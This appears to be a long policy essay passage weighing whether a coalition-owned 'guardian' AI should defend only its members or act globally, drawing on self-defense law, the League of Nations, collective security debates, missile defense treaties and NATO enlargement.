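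Members can defend themselves against missiles largely from home. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which reported that it and its partners had intercepted 99 percent of them. They shot down many outside Israeli airspace, but they didn't have to destroy the launchers in Iran. A members-only guardian could likewise intercept missiles without attacking the country that launched them. If the missiles carried nuclear warheads, though, even three hits out of 300 could be a catastrophe, and members would be much more tempted to strike first.

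Local protection also works against some cyberattacks. The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, but two months earlier Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. A guardian that kept members' software up to date could have protected them without accessing any foreign computers. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was harder to block. It began with a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it also used stolen passwords to spread even to computers that had the fix.

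Epidemics are the hardest of the three to classify. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, a strict quarantine kept American Samoa free of deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Few coalitions could seal themselves off like a small island. Vaccines are more practical for large countries, but in 2020 the first Western approval of a fully tested vaccine came almost eleven months after the coronavirus's genome was published. By then, about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days, but even that could be too slow against a virus designed to spread quickly and evade immunity.

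A guardian might shorten these delays itself. An AI able to disarm a foreign laboratory could probably also design vaccines and repair software much faster than people can. A more capable guardian would therefore need to act abroad less often, at least against diseases and ordinary cyberattacks. This seriously weakens the argument that the two mandates converge. The guardian's speed would help much less against a rival AI, because members' defenses would have to keep up with an opponent that was also improving.

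Defense at home can also deter. In its 2002 *National Security Strategy*, the George W. Bush administration wrote that being ready to limit the damage from weapons of mass destruction would discourage enemies from acquiring them, since they could no longer expect to achieve their aims. The document is much better known for arguing that the United States could not let its enemies strike first.

Limiting the guardian to action within members' territory is therefore most plausible for dangers whose damage members can absorb, block or repair at home. The coalition could require the guardian to try those measures before acting abroad. But someone would have to judge when they were insufficient, and destroying a danger at its source may look cheaper to members than years of spending on shelters, spare parts and vaccine plants. Much of the harm from acting abroad would fall on people with no vote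 over the guardian.

### How self-defense moved abroad

States have long made this kind of judgment, and lawyers usually begin with the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been carrying supplies to rebels against Canada's colonial government. On the night of December 29, 1837, a Canadian militia party under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set fire to the boat. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, recounts that probably one American died, but the dispute lasted for years. In 1841 the American general Winfield Scott put the chance of another war with Britain at 50 percent. Craig Forcese, the historian of the affair, thinks this may have been much too high, though the danger was real.

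The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard but disputed whether the raid had met it. Lawyers now use Webster's words, the *Caroline* test, to decide when a state may act in self-defense before an attack has begun, which they call anticipatory self-defense. Forcese argues that the raid was not anticipatory, because the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland weeks earlier. Waxman agrees, and admits to having mistaken the raid for anticipatory self-defense in the past.

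Many governments and lawyers think the UN Charter does not allow anticipatory self-defense, because Article 51 preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". The Mail & Guardian reported that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, repeated this view after the 2026 strikes on Iran. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the strikes and cites the Pentagon's law of war manual for the opposing view that states have kept their older right to respond to imminent attacks.

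Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) takes a position between the two. A state may strike first if its opponent has prepared an immediate attack and decided to launch it. By the paper's account, Egypt had done both when Israel struck in 1967. A preventive war, started early because the balance of forces still favors the attacker, remains unlawful.

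Even this test suits a guardian badly. It might cover a government that had loaded a virus into weapons and ordered their use. But a careless laboratory, or a company training an AI it couldn't control, has not decided to attack anyone. Wallander and Keohane would call these risks, while the law of self-defense deals with threats. The Security Council could still call them threats to the peace. Both guardians might therefore shut down the same laboratory, but a members-only guardian would find it harder to justify this as self-defense. A coalition with a global mandate would also be constrained, since Chatham House holds that using force in the global interest requires Security Council authorization.

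The Bush administration tried to widen the test in 2002. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would not visibly mass armies on a border, so governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to weapons that an enemy could hide and use without warning. The United States would act even if it was uncertain when and where the enemy would attack. In a passage that PBS (2002) quoted, the administration promised to defeat terrorists by "identifying and destroying the threat before it reaches our borders".

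Its reasoning was that a greater threat makes inaction riskier. If a catastrophe would do harm *L*, acting against it would do harm *C*, and the catastrophe will happen with probability *p* unless someone acts, then acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, an operation that would kill 1,000 people but certainly prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill ten million would pass this test if the chance of the pandemic was above one in 10,000. A guardian whose only job is to prevent catastrophes would nearly always face a very large *L*, so a mandate based on this reasoning could permit violence on very weak evidence. The United States invaded Iraq the next year, citing weapons of mass destruction, and its own inspectors later found no stockpiles.

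Steinberg (2005) observed in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* that the 2002 strategy drew attention because it seemed to claim a new and broad right to use force against latent threats. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* warned that other countries resented the United States for claiming a right of preemption that it did not grant to others. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state with good evidence of a distant danger should take the matter to the Security Council. An opinion piece in The Statesman goes further, arguing that preventive self-defense has no legal basis today and that most states reject it.

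A narrower argument is that a state may act in the last window before it is too late. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, D'Alessandra explained that the legality of the June 2025 strikes depended on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon at the time. Another lawyer, commenting separately on the American attack on a nuclear site, said it was well known that no weapon existed there or would for months or years. If the target were an AI model, the window might close when training ended, because its developers could then copy it to places the guardian didn't know about. This would be a stronger reason to act early than a half-built bomb, but the guardian would be acting before anyone could be sure what the finished model would do.

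The 2026 strikes revealed a problem specific to alliances. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the United States had faced an imminent threat because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would have responded by attacking American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objects that this adds one uncertain prediction to another. A state also can't claim self-defense against retaliation for an attack it helped plan. It must first withdraw from the plan and use whatever influence it has to stop its partner. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, concluded that the official American letter to the UN also failed to identify a legal basis for the war.

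A members-only guardian could face the same situation. If one member was about to attack an excluded state, and that state was likely to retaliate against the whole coalition, the other members could order the guardian to disarm that state first. They could sincerely call this self-defense. A mandate could rule it out by forbidding the guardian to preempt retaliation that a member had provoked.

When the danger comes from a private group, governments often rely on another doctrine, which allows force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. Waxman quotes a British official who wrote of the *Caroline* affair in 1838 that the American authorities were "either unable or unwilling to prevent aggression against Canada". The United States had made a similar case against Spain when it sent troops into Spanish Florida in 1817 and 1818. In 2014 it used the doctrine to justify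 striking the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

Critics, including the governments of Mexico and Brazil, have objected that Article 51 contains no such exception and that the host country may not have attacked anyone. The state that wants to use force also decides whether its neighbor has done enough. A guardian would make this problem worse, because almost any government would look unable, compared with a very powerful AI, to police its own laboratories and computer networks.

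In cyberspace, the United States has dropped the requirement of an imminent armed attack. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward" by disrupting malicious activity at its source, even when that activity fell below the level of armed conflict. During that year's midterm elections, the military's Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that had been spreading political disinformation. The policy is a closer precedent for a guardian's daily work than the *Caroline*, since it involves constant operations in foreign networks. It also gives less reason to hope that good defenses at home would keep a guardian from operating abroad, because the Pentagon decided that hardening American networks was not enough.

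Governments disagree about whether such operations are legal. France stated in 2019 that a cyberattack on French systems could violate its sovereignty even if it caused no physical damage. Britain had argued a year earlier that international law contains no separate sovereignty rule against such intrusions. Cyber Command also searches for intruders in other countries' networks at their governments' invitation, which avoids the sovereignty objection. A guardian could do the same in any excluded state that invited it.

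NATO widened its role without changing its treaty. DVIDS's *NATO Updates Strategic Concept* noted that by late 1998 the alliance had carried out its first military operations outside its own territory. In April 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, NATO's leaders approved a Strategic Concept that made room for "non-Article 5 crisis response operations", which don't depend on an attack on a member. The allies placed these mainly in and around the Euro-Atlantic area, but wrote that their security also had to take account of "the global context". The risks they listed included terrorism, sabotage, organized crime, interrupted supplies of vital resources and large movements of refugees, and a distant conventional war could easily cause several of these at once.

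The allies acknowledged the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace but did not require its approval for every operation. Critics pointed to Article 53 of the UN Charter, which bars regional organizations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorization. Defenders replied that NATO is a self-defense alliance under Article 51, so Article 53 doesn't apply. That is harder to argue for an operation that isn't a response to an attack. In Germany, the Party of Democratic Socialism argued in court that the new concept amended the treaty and therefore needed parliament's consent. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the claim in 2001.

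NATO gave itself more freedom to act outside its territory, but the allies never promised to protect anyone new. They would decide on crisis operations case by case and by consensus, and each ally could choose whether to take part.

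## Why has collective security usually failed, and would a guardian AI change that?

Each NATO ally may stay out of a crisis operation, but pure collective security obliges every state to take part, even one with nothing at stake. Governments have rarely accepted that obligation. A coalition considering a global mandate would want to know why, and whether a guardian AI would remove their objections.

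### What collective security needs

In *Swords into Plowshares*, Inis Claude divided the requirements of collective security into states of mind and facts about the world. Governments have to regard peace everywhere as their own concern and trust others to do the same. The system also needs near-universal membership, several countries of comparable strength, and armaments low enough to leave states vulnerable to outside pressure. In 1991 Charles and Clifford Kupchan, two American foreign-policy scholars who were more hopeful about the idea, set less demanding requirements. No state could be too strong for the others to overpower together, and the major powers needed compatible views of an acceptable international order and some minimal sense of political community.

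In practice, collective security depends on four conditions. States must agree on who the aggressor is and be willing to fight for countries they have no close ties to. The willing states must have enough combined power to win, and no state can be too strong for the others to restrain.

Willingness and power depend on each other. Suppose an aggressor has 20 percent of the world's military power, and states holding half of the rest join forces against it. Their coalition has 40 percent, twice as much as the aggressor. If the aggressor has 40 percent, a coalition with half of the rest has only 30 percent and would probably lose. Stopping a stronger aggressor therefore takes more states, and joining is also more dangerous for each of them.

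### Manchuria and Abyssinia

On September 18, 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The Japanese army used the incident as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League of Nations three days later. In October the League's Council voted thirteen to one to call for a withdrawal by November 16, but the resolution needed a unanimous vote and Japan voted against it.

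In December the Council appointed a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton. By the time the commission reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had set up a client state there. Lytton's report, published that October, rejected Japan's claim of self-defense, and the League's Assembly adopted its findings in February 1933. Japan kept Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League, which imposed no sanctions. Britain had abandoned the gold standard on the day China appealed, and no European government wanted a war in East Asia during a depression. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had more at stake in the region, were not members.

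Ethiopia, then often called Abyssinia, was a much clearer case for the League. E-IR's *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* notes that China and Ethiopia both began by appealing to the League, which suggests they believed in it. Before the invasion, The New Republic's *Ethiopia* reported that "nobody doubts that Italy intends to make war" and that Mussolini was only waiting for the rainy season to end. Italy attacked on October 3, 1935. Four days later the Council found that Italy had violated the League's Covenant by going to war, and about fifty states agreed to sanctions.

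They stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned exports of some materials, including rubber and tin. They left out oil, which the Italian army could hardly do without, partly because American companies could have gone on selling it. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. London and Paris wanted Mussolini's help against Germany, and in December their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly drew up a plan to give Italy control of much of Ethiopia. The plan collapsed when newspapers published it, but Italian troops took Addis Ababa the following May, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

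The League took seventeen months to reach a verdict on Manchuria and four days on Ethiopia, and both aggressors kept what they had taken. Faster fact-finding made little difference when the members didn't want to act on the facts. They probably had the power to stop Italy in Ethiopia, since the British navy could have closed the Suez Canal.

The League's whole record in the 1930s is hardly better. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, counts six serious tests in that decade and finds that the League failed them all. The other four were the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland, Japan's 1937 invasion of China and the Soviet attack on Finland. The Rhineland is debatable, because Germany broke its treaties by sending troops into its own territory, but excluding it still leaves five failures. The League had done better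 in the 1920s, when it settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands and pressed foreign troops to leave Albania, but those disputes were small and no great power was then bent on conquest.

### The army the UN never got

The UN's founders hoped to correct the League's weakness by promising the Security Council troops in advance, under Article 43 of the Charter. The Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out the details. In April 1947 the committee reported agreement on many general principles but not on the forces themselves. The United States wanted about twenty divisions, while the Soviet Union thought twelve were enough. Washington also wanted each power to contribute what suited it, which for the Americans meant many ships and aircraft. Moscow insisted on equal contributions of every kind because it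 feared that Western forces would otherwise dominate. They also disagreed about where to base the troops between operations and how soon they must withdraw afterward. By the summer of 1948 the committee had told the Council it could get no further, so the Council had to rely on states that volunteered forces in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991.

A jointly owned guardian would be the standing force Article 43 never produced, but its owners would have to settle similar disputes over who hosts the data centers and who supplies the chips. Forethought's plan, which gives the United States half the data centers and a majority of the votes, has the kind of imbalance the Soviet Union refused to accept.

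### Could collective security ever have worked?

Hopes for collective security revived when the Cold War ended. In *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* (1992), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that enthusiasts had confused cause and effect, since peace among the great powers had made collective security look practical but had not resulted from it. Lagon quotes a similar observation by Earl Ravenal, that the idea prospers just after general wars, when the victors briefly agree and can label the losers the aggressors. Betts also suggested that collective security might do more harm if it worked than if it failed, because governments that kept their promises could turn small wars into large ones.

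Realists such as Mearsheimer think states compete for power because nobody above them can guarantee their safety. His central objection to collective security is that a state that gives up alliances and relies on everyone's promises needs to be very sure the others will defend it. Yet the system exists because some states can't be trusted, and its supporters don't explain how governments would tell which ones. Mearsheimer also lists nine practical requirements that he thinks states are unlikely to meet, from identifying the aggressor to sharing the costs. Even Claude, who sympathized with the idea, wrote in 1992 that some thirty years earlier he had concluded that putting it into practice was "not a possibility to be taken seriously".

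The Kupchans replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that Mearsheimer had attacked only the most ambitious version, in which every state must respond automatically. They preferred a concert, in which a few major powers consult regularly and decide case by case. An aggressor would probably still face a larger coalition than if each state looked after itself, and governments that worked together would learn more about one another's intentions. If distant members did not join, the states with vital interests could still form the coalition they would have formed without the concert.

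That last point is fair for strong states but less so for weak ones. Mearsheimer warns that a country that has relied on collective security instead of preparing to defend itself will be in deep trouble if collective security fails. Ethiopia was in something like this position. In July 1935 Britain stopped licensing arms exports to both Italy and Ethiopia, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons.

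Mearsheimer also argues that a concert is not a form of collective security, because its members cooperate only while the balance of power suits them. He says the Concert of Europe worked fairly well only from 1815 to 1823. The Kupchans' case for a concert is stronger than their case for universal promises, but a concert cannot restrain a major power that the others are unwilling to confront. A guardian run by a few states would have the same weakness.

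In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, the Harvard professor Stephen Walt (2025) largely agrees with Mearsheimer. He writes that collective security in the classical sense can't have died, because "It was never alive". It requires governments to agree on who is dangerous and to take great risks when their own interests aren't involved, and some will always prefer to let others do the work. Walt's judgment is a little too harsh on the League, since about fifty states did accept some economic loss to punish Italy.

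Walt views looser arrangements, such as arms control and alliances, more favorably, but thinks they are weakening too. Fakti's *From NATO to Asia* (2026), which follows the essay closely, says one reason is that allies no longer agree on the main threats. European governments disagree about Russia, while Washington increasingly wants to concentrate on China. A coalition with a members-only guardian would have the same trouble deciding which threats it should counter.

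### Which obstacles a guardian would remove

Most obviously, a guardian that could stop an invasion by itself would spare its owners from sending soldiers to die for strangers, which Mearsheimer thinks democracies are especially reluctant to do. But some governments would still have good reasons to refuse to intervene. Britain's hesitation in 1935 had at least as much to do with losing Italy as a partner against Germany as with losing soldiers, and a guardian would not solve that problem. An aggressor could also retaliate by cutting off trade or firing missiles at members' cities.

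A guardian AI should make free riding much less of a problem during a crisis. Suppose ten states would each gain $2 billion from the end of a distant war that would cost $10 billion to stop. Their combined gain would be $20 billion, but none of them would pay $10 billion alone, and each would like the others to pay. If a guardian could stop the war for $1 billion, any one of the ten would gain even if it paid the full cost. The members would still argue over the cost of building the guardian, much as NATO's allies argue over defense budgets. They would also have a new worry, because a member that found it worthwhile to intervene alone might order the guardian to do so against the wishes of the rest.

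A guardian AI would also shorten the delay before help arrives, though perhaps by less than the technology allows. Mearsheimer notes that the coalition to free Kuwait took more than six months to assemble, and doubts that threatened states will rely on help that arrives long after an enemy has conquered them. A guardian might act within minutes of getting its orders, but most of the delay would remain if its owners had to debate each case first.

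They could avoid this by instructing the guardian to respond to any invasion automatically. No treaty has been able to offer that assurance, and it would partly answer Mearsheimer's objection about trust. Claude thought states needed confidence in both the "effectiveness and impartiality" of the system, and an automatic response would provide much of the confidence in effectiveness. But Mearsheimer expects governments, above all democratic ones, to insist on debating a war before they join it. The owners would presumably also want an off switch in case the guardian made a mistake. Once they had one, a threatened state would again depend on their resolve.

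A guardian would be good at finding facts. With satellite images and intercepted messages, it might have shown within hours who set off the explosion near Mukden. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how concerts of great powers form, argued that states cooperate more easily when they can see what others are doing and get "timely warning" of a betrayal. But other governments would have to believe the guardian. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite photographs and recordings as evidence of Iraqi weapons that inspectors never found. An excluded state would have good reason to ask for the raw data, and the coalition might not want to reveal how it had collected them.

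Facts alone don't settle who the aggressor is. The League and then the UN spent decades trying to define aggression, and the reference article *Collective Security* cites the objection that any definition would be "a signpost for the guilty and a trap for the innocent". The definition the UN adopted in 1974 treats the first use of force as initial evidence of aggression, but lets the Security Council decide otherwise in light of the circumstances. So even if a guardian AI proved who used force first, states could still dispute who the aggressor was.

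Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which began in December 1978, is a hard case of this kind. Mearsheimer cites it as a conquest that was probably justified, because it drove Pol Pot's murderous government from power. A guardian with orders to stop every invasion would have protected Pol Pot. To avoid the question of blame, the coalition might instead tell the guardian to do whatever would save the most lives. But if Italy was going to defeat Ethiopia anyway in 1935, an immediate Ethiopian surrender might have saved the most lives. A guardian that reasoned this way would encourage strong states to attack weak ones.

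A vote among the members wouldn't necessarily produce a better judgment. In *The Ethics of Collective Security*, Hendrickson (1993) drew on the Gulf War to warn that smaller countries may join a collective action for their own reasons, such as not wanting to offend a larger partner. Members that depended on the largest one for chips or AI models would have a strong incentive to agree with it about who the aggressor was.

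A guardian strong enough to defeat any aggressor by itself would make the condition of sufficient combined power much easier to meet, because the coalition wouldn't need most of the world to join the fight. But the states that controlled the guardian would then be too strong for anyone else to restrain, which violates the Kupchans' first condition. Owning a guardian also wouldn't make those states willing to restrain themselves or their friends. Mearsheimer found it hard to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, even if the rest of the world called them aggressors.

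### The brake that reluctance provides

Reluctance to fight for strangers has also sometimes kept wars from spreading. In *Collective Security Reexamined* (1953), Kenneth Thompson described how governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries treated a war as a kind of duel. Neighbors tried to contain it, and for a time they sometimes preserved "islands of peace in a warring world". Collective security requires them to join in instead, which is why Betts feared that it could spread wars. Mearsheimer makes the same objection, citing Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, where Western governments tried to seal off the fighting. That policy had terrible consequences, since about 100,000 people died in Bosnia alone, but the fighting did not grow into a war between great powers.

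A guardian that could intervene with little risk to the coalition's own people would weaken this check. Governments already find it easier to avoid scrutiny when their own soldiers are safe. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that it didn't need Congress's approval to continue past the usual 60-day limit, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. A guardian's intervention would put even fewer of the coalition's people in danger, so parliaments and voters might scrutinize it less.

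Frequent intervention would be dangerous even if each case looked safe. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024. Most were civil wars that the League would have left alone, but a guardian with a broad mandate to prevent catastrophe might intervene in them. If it intervened in 60 wars, and each intervention had an independent 1 percent chance of drawing in a hostile great power, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

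The guardian might do better than that. If aggressors expected it to stop them, fewer would attack, and it could end some wars before outside powers had time to take sides. But even if each intervention carried only a 0.1 percent risk of a confrontation between great powers, the risk over sixty interventions would be about 6 percent.

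## What would excluded states fear from a guardian that protects only its members?

A guardian that protects only its members would stay out of most foreign wars, but it could endanger excluded states without attacking them. The coalition might feel so safe from retaliation that it starts attacking or threatening outsiders itself. Aggressors and criminals who could no longer harm members might target states with no guardian instead. Even if neither happened, outsiders could fall so far behind in technology and wealth that they could never again refuse the coalition's demands.

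### When defense looks like offense

The fear of attack is a security dilemma, and some security dilemmas are much worse than others. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained the difference with two variables. One is whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a government that only wants to be safe can build forts, which can't be used to invade anyone. The other is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to protect one's own. This depends on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack, and on whether it is better to strike first. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

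| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and strike first, as aggressors do. | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe. |
| **Offense and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders wrongly believed attackers would win quickly. In most other periods, offense and defense looked alike but defense had the advantage.

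A guardian's offensive and defensive abilities would be very hard to tell apart. An AI that can find a flaw in a member's power grid to repair it can find the same flaw in an outsider's grid and exploit it. Jervis argued that peaceful states usually get some warning of aggression, because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. But a coalition could turn its guardian from defense to attack by changing its instructions, and outsiders might get no warning before the attack began.

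It is less clear whether attack or defense would have the advantage. Between two equally capable guardians, defense might well win, since each could repair its own side's weaknesses before the other found them. But an excluded state might have no guardian. The coalition would then find it easy both to defend itself and to attack, while the outsider would find both hard. Jervis noted that a state that becomes invulnerable through superior power doesn't reassure others, because its safety "provides a base from which it can exploit others".

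A protected member could also exploit third parties. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would change their foreign policies. The forts threatened nobody, but in 1938 Germany annexed Austria and part of Czechoslovakia. Similarly, even if the guardian never left a coalition member's territory, a small state next door might fear it because nobody else would dare to help if the member attacked.

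Jervis also gives outsiders a reason to be less afraid. Coalitions of roughly equal states have seldom launched campaigns of conquest, because the partners expect to quarrel over the gains. Most such campaigns have had one dominant leader, like Napoleon's France. If every member of a coalition had to approve an attack, at least one would probably object. Outsiders would be much less reassured if one member held most of the votes, as the United States would in Forethought's plan.

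The coalition could try to prove that its intentions were peaceful, but Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, suggests that this would be risky. When defense has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states alike buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions. A government then has to make large concessions to show that it means no harm. A coalition might have to give up the guardian's access to foreign networks, for example, which would put its own members in some danger.

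### A shield against retaliation

Missile defense is the closest precedent, because governments have argued about it in these terms for more than half a century. Suppose an excluded state has 1,000 nuclear warheads and its rival has a shield that stops 90 percent of them. If the excluded state strikes first, about 100 warheads get through, so the shield hardly protects its owner. But if the owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, only about 10 of the remaining 100 get through. The shield is therefore much more useful to an owner who strikes first than to one who is attacked.

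If interceptions are independent, the 99 percent shield also gives the attacker a 37 percent chance of suffering no hits (0.99¹⁰⁰). To get ten warheads through again on average, the excluded state would need 1,000 surviving warheads instead of 100. It would have a strong reason to build many more missiles, or to launch the ones it had at the first sign of trouble. The risk of losing even one city might deter a cautious government from starting a war, but the excluded state can't be sure its rival is cautious.

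When peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, the usual meaning of defense is reversed. In that situation, Jervis wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". A guardian could protect its members better than any set of interceptors, because it might also find hidden submarines, disable launch systems and warn of an attack in time to stop it.

American and Soviet leaders partly accepted this logic in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972). In its preamble, they agreed that limiting missile defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty banned both countries from defending their whole territory. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, and in 1974 they agreed to keep only one site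 each. Interceptors around silos protect a country's ability to retaliate without protecting its cities, so they do less to encourage a first strike.

Article IX also barred both countries from transferring such systems to other states or deploying them abroad. As a result, neither superpower could cover its allies with a shared shield, which is roughly what a members-only guardian would do. Under Article XV, either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, saying the United States needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states.

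Russia did not begin an immediate buildup when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an undersea nuclear drone and other new weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. An excluded state would probably look for ways around a guardian too. A promise to limit the guardian would also reassure that state less than the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses reassured Russia. A national missile shield takes years to build, so Russia had far longer to prepare than the six months' notice the treaty required, but a coalition that had already built its guardian could lift the limits on it overnight.

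### Offers to share the shield

The Soviet Union had faced a much more ambitious shield in 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. In October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan's last offer was for both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for those ten years while continuing the research and testing it allowed.

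*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) collects both governments' records. Reagan thought of SDI as insurance against a madman getting missiles after the superpowers had disarmed, but to Gorbachev it looked like an attempt to take the arms race into space and perhaps to prepare a first strike. Soviet officials also worried that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Gorbachev's scientists had advised that the shield would probably not work and that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. So a government may risk a great deal to stop a rival's shield even when its own experts doubt the shield will work.

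Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev dismissed the offer as ridiculous, since the United States would not even share milking machines. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their plan called for "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow couldn't accept it. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev might have done better to take Reagan at his word, because the United States would then have been under pressure to deliver, even though its own military would probably have objected. That may be so, but the Soviet Union would have been disarming on the basis of a promise that later presidents could break.

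Excluded states would find an offer to share the guardian even harder to believe. Giving them a working copy would also give them its ability to attack, which the coalition's members would be unlikely to accept. If the coalition kept the guardian and promised to protect an excluded state, that state would have no control over it, and the coalition could withdraw the protection in a quarrel.

The two countries tried again after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a global defense system that would draw on both American and Russian technology. That June, Yeltsin and George H. W. Bush agreed to work with allies and other interested states on a concept for a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks. Officials discussed sharing early-warning data and cooperating on technology, but the Clinton administration let the talks lapse. In 2000 the two governments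 agreed to open a center in Moscow to exchange data on missile launches, but they never did.

The 1992 talks are still the most encouraging part of this history. Russia could join them partly because a shield against a few dozen missiles would have done little against its thousands of warheads. A guardian designed only to stop small attacks might reassure a large nuclear power in the same way, but it would not help most excluded states, which have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

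Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield in 2025 with Golden Dome, a planned system of interceptors on the ground and in space. In a joint statement that May, Russia and China called it "deeply destabilizing" and complained that the United States had stopped recognizing the link between offensive and defensive arms. After Trump announced a price of $175 billion later that month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of pursuing absolute security for itself at others' expense. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling missile defense a sovereign matter for the United States but adding that the two countries would need to talk about strategic stability. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its preamble had acknowledged the link between offense and defense.

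The difference in tone may reflect diplomacy more than fear, since Moscow was then trying to improve relations with Trump. But China has more reason to worry. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while Russia had more than 4,000, so a first strike combined with a good shield could leave China far less able to retaliate.

Even a friendly government can dislike the terms of an offer to protect it. Trump said in May 2025 that joining Golden Dome would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became the 51st American state.

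### NATO's neighbors

NATO's enlargement is a more disputed example. The alliance had 16 members when the Cold War ended and now has 32, several of them on Russia's border. Mearsheimer argued in a 2014 article that the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO threatened Russia's core interests and that any great power would have reacted. On this reading, Russia faces a security dilemma. One example is the American missile defense base in Romania, which began operating in 2016 and uses launchers closely related to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States says the base has neither the equipment nor the software to fire Tomahawks, but Russia can't easily check.

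Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that Putin was much more afraid of a successful democracy in Ukraine than of NATO. Finland's entry into the alliance in 2023 partly supports their argument. It roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia, yet Russia moved many of its troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. But Russia badly needed those troops, and it may have trusted its nuclear weapons to keep NATO out.

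If an excluded state fears attack, the coalition can try to reassure it with inspections and limits on where the guardian can act. But if the state fears losing the power to coerce its neighbors, those measures won't help, because the guardian is meant to protect those neighbors.

Georgia and Ukraine had the opposite worry, that NATO would not protect them. At their Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO's leaders said both countries would one day become members but gave them no date and no protection in the meantime. Russia went to war with Georgia that August, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NATO's members have sent Ukraine many weapons but have not fought for it, and Russia has not openly invaded any of them.

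This doesn't prove that drawing a line around the members made the outsiders less safe. The allies hesitated to admit Georgia and Ukraine partly because both were already in disputes with Russia, so they would have been in unusual danger anyway. Historians still disagree about whether a speech by Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, had much to do with the start of the Korean War. In January 1950 he described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Finland and Sweden, however, saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a warning about staying outside NATO. They applied to join in May 2022, less than three months after the invasion, and Britain promised to help them if anyone attacked before they became members. A coalition could likewise have its guardian protect applicants from the day they applied.

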